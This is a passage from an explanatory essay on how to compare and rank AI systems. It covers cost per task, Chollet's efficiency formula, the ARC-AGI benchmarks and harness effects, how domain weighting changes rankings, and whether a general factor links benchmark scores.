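C is better than A and B at every price, so we can rank it above both. But the curves for A and B cross somewhere between $10 and $100 a task. At $1 a task, A solves four times as many tasks as B, while at $100, B solves about one and a half times as many as A. If we ranked the systems by their best ratio of tasks solved to dollars spent, A would rank far above B. Yet someone choosing between the two who needs three-quarters of the tasks solved would have to choose B.

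Real systems can be just as hard to rank. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long work tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 per cent of the tasks at $51.41 per task, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9 per cent at $16.29 per task. Carbon gets almost three times as much done per dollar, but Opus completes slightly more tasks, so neither ranks above the other.

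OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks below both, with 9.6 per cent at $53.99. But the ranking depends on the choice of tasks. SemiAnalysis found that Astra scores highest if we leave out the three fields where safety filters limited it.

Sometimes one system both scores higher and takes less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, from simulated timings, and Astra might not still rank first if we also counted money.

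### Chollet's formula

Computing time and money are not the only things that can make up for a lack of intelligence. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet, who was then at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

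I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ_C p(C) × G / (P + E)].

The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which he calls the scope. The other terms are:

- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and **ω** is the value we place on solving it.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning a sequence of practice examples and feedback that gets the system to that level, and **p(C)** is its probability. If the system gets there only half the time, these probabilities add up to a half.
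- **P** is the system's priors, or how much of the solution it had before it began to practise.
- **E** is its experience, or how much relevant new information it received during practice.
- **G** is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution is still missing after we combine the system's starting knowledge with the simplest rule that fits the practice examples.

Chollet defines the last three terms with Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task. K(S) is its length, and K(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X to work from. Then

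P = [K(S) − K(S | starting system)] / K(S)

E = Σ_t [K(S | system at step t) − K(S | system and data at step t)] / K(S)

G = K(S | starting system, R) / K(S),

where R is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice examples.

He illustrates generalisation difficulty, G, with points on a line. During training, the learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails in the test, where −0.1 is true. A learner that remembers both training points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. If −0.1 had been false, the simplest rule would have given the right answer and copying the nearer point would have given the wrong one. G therefore depends on which test the examiner sets, and examiners who want a high G must look for tests in which the simplest rule fails.

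In a made-up example, four learners all master a task whose solution is 100 bits long, and θ, ω and the probability of the curriculum all equal 1.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick beginner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Slow beginner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Well-prepared learner | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Program with the answer built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

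The slow beginner needs to hear the same lesson more than once, and Chollet counts the information each time, so its experience is higher and its score lower. The well-prepared learner needs half as much practice as the quick beginner, but it also scores half as much because the task was closer to what it already knew. The program with the answer built in scores zero, even though it performs the task perfectly.

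Chollet measures a different kind of efficiency from Yudkowsky. He deliberately leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk, though he says they could be added. Evolution does badly on both measures, but AIXI could do well on Chollet's because it learns as much as it can from each observation. On Yudkowsky's, it would score zero bits per operation because it needs unlimited computation. A lookup table could take very little computation to run and still do badly on Chollet's measure, because somebody had to fill in all the answers.

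Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because P, E and G rely on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. We would also need to know the shortest solution to every task in the scope and how likely each curriculum was. The scores depend on the choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's do. ω and θ are easy to write down, but Chollet says they are subjective.

Priors are especially difficult to measure for a language model, because they include everything it learned before it was given the task. Chollet admits that measuring them in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

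### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), to hold these quantities steady instead of calculating them. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The test-taker has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new input. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle.

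ARC gives every person and machine the same few examples for each task, which limits experience. The tasks require only basic knowledge of objects, counting, geometry and goals, which is meant to make people's and machines' priors similar. Each task is unique, so that nobody can prepare for it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

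The score is only the share of tasks solved, so a test-taker can still make up for a lack of insight with computing power. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the tasks by searching through huge numbers of programs built from hand-written operations. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started to run the tests, now plots each system's score against its cost per task on its *Leaderboard*.

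ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90 per cent on both tests. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto said the model had set a new standard for efficiency and called its cost per task negligible.

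In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. This matched the previous best scores at slightly higher cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 was therefore slightly less efficient on these two tests than the previous best systems.

These scores may owe a lot to practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which introduces the next test in the series, describes how a developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in the grids to the colours ARC uses, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, which shows that the model had seen ARC tasks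 or descriptions of them. It doesn't show how much they helped, but it does mean that people and machines no longer start with similar knowledge.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency directly. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. She gets no instructions, so she has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

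The designers tried to make each game new. They compared the length of a single program that could solve two games with the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game. If the single program was at least 50 per cent shorter, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical substitute for Chollet's comparisons of program length. The designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some easy opening levels. Finishing one of the harder levels is therefore worth at least 13 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, with random play as the baseline.

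Ten people tried each game. The designers ranked those who finished a level by the number of actions they took, and used the upper-median player as the baseline. That means the third-best player if four or five people finished. If this person took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

min(1.15, h / a)².

An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. The designers square the ratio of the person's actions to the AI's because they thought 50 per cent was too generous for an AI that needs twice as many actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the total weight of the levels the AI finishes.

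This score combines how much of the game a system completes with how efficiently it plays, and we might want to measure these separately. An AI that finishes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the baseline player, then gets stuck, scores 40 per cent. An AI that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent. Someone who only wants the game finished would prefer the second AI, despite its lower score.

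The measure also leaves out thinking, so if an AI reasons for an hour before a move, only the move counts. The foundation says it has combined data, time, computing power and risk into one number, but the number doesn't reflect computing power. Actions are a reasonable stand-in for experience in Chollet's sense, since each one gives the player new information about the game, but they don't measure what the player knew beforehand.

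The human baseline is also easy to misread. When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games.

### From 0.50 to 99.9 per cent

No leading model reached 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The foundation's paper, as revised in April, ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40 and GPT-5.4 with 0.20. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the original figures, with Gemini first at 0.37 per cent and Opus third at 0.25. Those scores used a harder baseline, the second-best of the ten players. The switch to an easier baseline doesn't fully explain the differences, because GPT-5.4's score fell from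 0.26 to 0.20. But the ranking clearly meant little when every score was this low.

Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. Alberto, writing when Sol held the record, guessed that a model would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued, and one did in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for Astra on the 55 hidden games used to test commercial models. The two sets differ only in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember.

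| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

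In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier private reasoning, and the software summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

We can't assume that a system gets a better score by spending more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that longer reasoning typically brings diminishing gains, but Astra's results in the Standard harness don't follow that pattern. Its run at maximum effort has both the highest score and the lowest cost, and it scores much higher with no reasoning than with a little. A model that thinks harder at the start may need fewer turns later, which would explain the lower cost.

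With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once the model has worked out the rules. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games.

Astra is more efficient than people if we count actions, but less efficient if we count dollars. Its best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game they tried, not counting bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, which would make Astra about half a million times as expensive. This second comparison is unfair to Astra, because OpenAI's price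 has to cover chips and staff as well as electricity.

### Is the score for the model or the harness?

At first the foundation wanted its official scores to be measured without a harness. It had tested one that researchers designed around three of the public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another game. The foundation concluded that a specially built harness mostly measures the intelligence of the people who built it.

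OpenAI raised a different problem in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

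The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but OpenAI's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the hidden ones. The public games are easier, and the foundation never uses them for official scores. With the official software, Sol got 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones. So OpenAI's result is good evidence that memory matters, but not that Sol is better than Opus 5.

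Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but said general settings available to every customer were fair. Companies offer different settings, which makes comparisons less even, but he thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also criticises reports, including one of its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, because those scores come from different harnesses. Both criticisms are fair, but the headline goes too far. The harness lets Astra use what it has learned, but Sol, a weaker model, had much the same kind of memory in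 OpenAI's experiment and got only 38.3 per cent, on easier games. Astra also got 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, twice Opus 5's score.

Which score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, since the human players could also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

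### Practice before the test

It is harder to account for what Astra knew before it started. If its developers had trained it on many similar games, it could need very few actions in a new one without being an unusually good learner. In Chollet's terms, it would have strong priors and little experience, and ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience.

There is some evidence of this problem with Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test can't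 show what data Anthropic used.

The same could be true of Astra, which came out later. ARC Prize designed its hidden games to differ from the public ones, so Astra can't have got its score just by memorising the public games. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much practice it had with similar games. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

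One way to compare systems more fairly is to give them all the same resources, as Yudkowsky's partial ordering requires. The ARC-AGI-3 competition on the website Kaggle does this for computing power. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports that each entry runs offline on a single graphics processor for nine hours, on games that the entrants haven't seen. The paper lists these results separately from those of commercial models that play the public games with no limit on computing power. But the competition doesn't limit priors, because entrants build their systems specially for this test and can put as much of their own knowledge into them as they like.

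## Should every domain count equally?

If two systems have the same time, money and practice, we can compare them fairly on a single test. To compare their general power, we also have to combine results from many domains, which means choosing a list of domains, a weight for each one and a rule for combining the scores.

### How the choices change the winner

Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics, 90 in coding, 30 in vision and 10 in memory, while system B scores 60 in each. The table compares them in five ways.

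| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 55 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 39.5 | 60 |
| Weakest domain | 10 | 60 |
| Average with 40% each for mathematics and coding, 10% each for vision and memory | 76 | 60 |
| Plain average, with vision and memory merged into one domain | 66.7 | 60 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so one very low score reduces it sharply. B leads on the plain average, the geometric mean and the score in its weakest domain, but A leads if the tester cares mostly about mathematics and coding.

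A also leads in the last row, even though every domain there has the same weight. The tester has combined vision and memory into one domain, in which A averages 20. This cuts their combined weight from a half to a third. The effect of equal weights depends on how the tester divides up the domains, so equal weighting is less neutral than it sounds.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) replaces the list and weights with a probability distribution over tasks, and defines a system's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from that distribution. The paper points out that a plain average depends on how we sample the tasks and can hide important differences. For example, a system that fails only the easiest tasks could have the same average as one that fails only the hardest.

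They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and measure how widely a system's successes are spread along that scale. A smaller spread gives a higher generality score. This shows whether a system fails at a predictable difficulty, but the score can be misleading by itself. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond scores 1.22, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores only 0.11. Someone also still has to choose which tasks to include at each difficulty level.

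### Neutral, human or useful?

Advocates of neutrality would say that the list shouldn't favour any kind of mind. A list of human abilities can show where machines fall short of people, but it can't show where machines surpass people at abilities it leaves out. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, admit that AI systems already have abilities that don't fit their human-based list, such as perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A list based on bats' abilities would include echolocation, and most people would score close to zero on it.

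Nobody has a neutral list of domains. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing one by including every computable environment, but they had to weight environments by simplicity, and how simple an environment is depends on the choice of reference machine.

Chollet takes the opposite view, that a test of general intelligence needs a human frame of reference to be valid. One argument for this is that we need something to check the test against. We can check a new thermometer in melting ice because we already know what it should read there. People play a similar role for intelligence tests. That is why Legg and Veness blamed the test's environments, not the people, when a simple Q-learning program matched human scores.

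A human frame of reference doesn't justify reading a machine's score on a human test as we would a person's. Chollet makes this point about chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may play well only because its programmers were intelligent. A high score can therefore be much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person.

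Measuring machines against humans also doesn't assume that humans can learn everything. LeCun may be right that human intelligence is specialised, but we could still want to know whether a machine can do what people do.

A more practical approach is to give the most weight to tasks that people need done. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes one account of intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance", in which the result depends partly on who is measuring. Dhar and colleagues also want evaluation to reflect real use. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, which reflect human preferences, and found that models with higher ARC scores did not necessarily have higher LMArena ratings. An ARC score is therefore not a reliable guide for someone buying a chatbot, though ARC may still measure learning.

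Something can be useful without being intelligent, though. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone makes billions without being generally intelligent. Economic weights also change as machines improve. If a machine can do a job for pennies, few people will earn a wage for it, so the tasks that machines had mastered would gradually stop counting in a test weighted by wages.

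### Ten domains at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

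| Domain, each worth 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

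Long-term memory storage covers tasks such as remembering the name of someone the system met yesterday. Retrieval includes not making things up. For example, a system questioned about the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign should say that he never fought there. Both models were poor at avoiding such errors, and neither could store new memories to any useful extent.

The total of 57 depends heavily on how abilities are grouped into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory. If we merge them into one and weight the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's total rises to about 65. If we instead merge knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into a single domain of school subjects, the total falls to about 47. Either grouping would be a reasonable way to describe a person's abilities.

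The weights within the domains are also choices. Retrieval fluency, a group of six skills such as listing uses for a pencil, is worth 6 per cent of the total, while planning is worth 1 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 per cent and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the full ability profile along with the total.

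The list leaves out movement, touch and the specialised knowledge that particular jobs require. The examples are in English and aren't culturally neutral. The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 per cent requires mastery of everything on the list, including keeping a beat.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition unnecessarily narrow, and also inconsistent, because they don't think human cognition is general. They have a similar complaint about Hassabis's description of AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can, which seems to leave out physical tasks such as walking. Their criticism is fair if "general" has to mean broader than human abilities. But Hendrycks and colleagues say plainly that they are defining human-level AI, and a list of human abilities suits that purpose.

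*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favourable. It credits the definition with a precise standard of comparison and a century of experience in building tests, but finds it unclear whether a system must act on its own initiative or only perform when prompted. This could decide whether a system passes, since we would normally expect a versatile adult to start tasks herself as well as answer questions.

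### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

A plain average lets a system make up for a bad score in one domain with a good score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks this overstates how general current systems are. He uses a family of averages that includes the plain one,

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p),

where the s terms are the domain scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the weakest score. System A in the invented case gets 55 at p = 1, 39.5 at p = 0 and 25.7 at p = −1. B gets 60 every time because its scores are all equal.

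Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57, not 58.) GPT-5 falls mainly because it scores zero for long-term memory storage.

That zero also causes a mathematical problem. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. The result depends heavily on the size of this number. If we instead give GPT-5 1 per cent for memory storage and leave the other domains alone, its result on Fourati's measure rises from 24 to about 36. Nobody would notice the difference between 0 and 1 per cent when using the model, so a measure shouldn't depend so much on it.

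Fourati supports his lower figure by comparing it with the ARC-AGI-2 scores of two versions of GPT-5, which were about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Less than a year later, a newer model scored over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and learning requires a way to keep what one has learned. He also cites the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. But we can't infer from a pattern among people how much a particular weakness harms a machine, or even a particular person. A blind mathematician could score zero for visual processing, and a strict enough rule would then put her total near zero, which would be an absurd measure of her general power.

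How much a weakness matters also depends on whether the system can get around it. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers use a long context window, the text a model can consider at once, to make up for poor long-term memory. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say these create a brittle illusion of generality. A long context takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. This is a good reason to test long tasks directly. If a system with a workaround passes those tests too, it needs the missing ability less.

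*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) divides tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result. To reach a given level, the system must pass a threshold in every family, rather than have a high enough average across domains. If the threshold were 50 in each domain, B would pass and A would fail. This method suits jobs in which any serious weakness could cause a disaster. But because it uses the worst result, adding a test can only lower a system's score or leave it unchanged, so the choice of tests matters at least as much as it does for an average.

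### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks that give no total score. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the earlier one, Levels of AGI. It classifies systems by how well they do a task compared with people (performance) and by the range of tasks on which they reach a chosen level (generality).

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the thresholds. A "Competent" system must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system must outperform everyone. Under this scheme AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a Virtuoso, but only in a narrow domain. General systems from around 2024 were "Emerging", the level below Competent.

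The word "most" acts as a combining rule. A system could have no long-term memory and still reach a high level if most tasks didn't need it. The result also depends on where we set the pass mark. In the invented case, a pass mark of 50 gives B four passes and A two. At 70, A still has two, but B has none.

The framework covers cognitive tasks and doesn't require physical ability. One of its six principles, listed in *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), is "ecological validity", meaning that the tests should resemble things people do in real life. Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents* that the tasks should have real-world value, whether economic, social or artistic. The framework is therefore biased toward practical tasks as well as human ones, but it doesn't specify how much an artistic task, such as writing a poem, should count compared with an economic one, such as preparing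 a tax return.

Lassiter and Bent's survey includes the complaint that the framework recognises only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses a version with a middle category, "Broad", for systems that handle varied tasks in several domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises the framework for letting the laboratory that wrote it choose the benchmarks. Goldfeder and colleagues call the framework infeasible, as they did Legg and Hutter's definition.

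Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework is more specific about what to test. It deliberately uses people as its standard, although one of its authors, Shane Legg, had earlier worked with Hutter on a measure meant to favour no particular kind of mind. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of these, bring the total to ten.

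This list differs a good deal from the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, although both come from research on people. Hendrycks and colleagues make general knowledge a whole domain, spread social skills across several domains, and give speed a weight of 10 per cent. Burnell and colleagues treat general knowledge as part of memory, make social cognition a separate faculty, and don't include speed as a faculty. Research on human abilities limits what could go on such a list, but it doesn't settle how to divide it.

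Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. Unlike marks out of 100, these percentages have the same meaning in every domain, but they still depend on which people take part. Many adults can't write a computer program, so a system with very little coding skill might beat half the sample. A sample of professional programmers would set a much higher standard.

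The framework has no overall weights, but the tester still has to combine results from many tasks into a score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how. They also describe what different profiles would mean. For example, they expect a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties to perform well in many real-world settings.

Most people would fail that test. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be one in 11. A machine that passes would therefore have more even strengths than most people in the sample. A system that fails in one ability lacks the full human range, but it may still be as capable overall as a typical person.

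Burnell and colleagues don't treat response speed or creativity as separate faculties, and they don't cover touch and smell in detail. They also leave a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, out of the framework. They discuss all of these and think several need their own tests. The bigger limitation is that they haven't yet used the framework to score any real systems. Their example profiles are hypothetical, and they report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

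They disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They recognise that this can make the results harder to interpret. A system that looks up a historical date has shown that it can search, not that it can remember. At a minimum, they say, the people in the comparison should have the same tools. Testing with tools is fair if we want to know what the system can do, but someone trying to find out which part of a model needs improvement should test it without them.

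### When to favour some domains

A hospital that wants help reading scans should give vision a lot of weight and ignore music. The hospital wants to know which system will do its work best, and a balanced test would be less useful for finding that out. This uneven weighting is a flaw only if someone presents the hospital's ranking as a ranking of general power.

A government worried about dangerous AI also has reason to give some domains more weight, and shouldn't let a weakness elsewhere lower the score. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, separately from AGI and say that such systems could arrive before AGI. System A scores 90 in coding and 10 in memory. Its poor memory lowers its average, and lowers its geometric mean much further, but System A might still be more dangerous than System B.

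A list of domains based on human abilities is a poor choice for comparing very different minds, such as an octopus and a robot, because it could rank them by how closely they resemble us. It works well for checking a company's claim to have built human-level AI, but someone should set the list, the weights and the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise A's developer can give mathematics and coding 40 per cent each, B's developer can use a plain average, and both can claim to have won.

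Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to AGI is much less secure, because regrouping the domains changes the figure. When two systems have different strengths, a tester can report the weights at which the ranking changes. If mathematics and coding have equal weights, and vision and memory split the rest equally, A beats B whenever mathematics and coding together carry more than four-sevenths of the total. A buyer who knows what work she needs done can then judge whether mathematics and coding deserve more than that share.

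## Can one number compare today's AI systems?

When two systems have different strengths, their ranking depends on how much weight somebody chooses to give each test. But if systems that do well on one test usually do well on the others, the weights matter much less, and a single number can summarize many scores. We can use a method that psychologists developed for people to check whether today's AI systems show this pattern.

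### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored above average on one mental test tended to do better on very different ones too. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, or general intelligence, explained this pattern. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests and populations. One dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

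That dimension is the first principal component. To find it, we put the tests on a common scale by recording how many standard deviations each score is above or below the test's average. We then give each person a weighted sum of their scores, choosing the weights that spread these totals out as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or we could increase the spread just by using bigger weights. The second component is the weighted sum with the most spread among those uncorrelated with the first.

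If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, this share is 55 per cent. If the tests are uncorrelated, it is still 10 per cent with ten tests and 25 per cent with four, so a large share means less when there are few tests.

A strong general factor can appear in test scores even if nobody has a general ability. Suppose mental arithmetic draws equally on memory and number sense, reading on memory and vocabulary, and word problems on number sense and vocabulary. Suppose too that memory, number sense and vocabulary are unrelated in the people we test. Each pair of tests still shares one ability, so their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the first component accounts for 67 per cent of the variation. Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman in 1916.

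The factor also describes correlations across a population, which a single person or machine cannot have. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and sound systems than cheap ones, but no single part makes all three good. Manufacturers improve each separately because buyers will pay for it. AI developers could likewise be improving each ability separately.

### How far AI tests agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects AI test results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. Every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

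If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 77 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.79 means they agree about 80 per cent of the time, and 0.68 about 75 per cent. So a test from another category typically predicts which model will score higher almost as well as a second test from the same category does.

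These figures are probably too high for anyone choosing between current models, because they include models released years apart. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would put those two in the same order. Suppose two tests are run on three generations of four models each. Both tests rank every model above all those from earlier generations, but they put the four models within each generation in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the tests is −1 within each generation and 0.79 across all twelve models.

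Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, tried to remove the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half the scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each score's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive.

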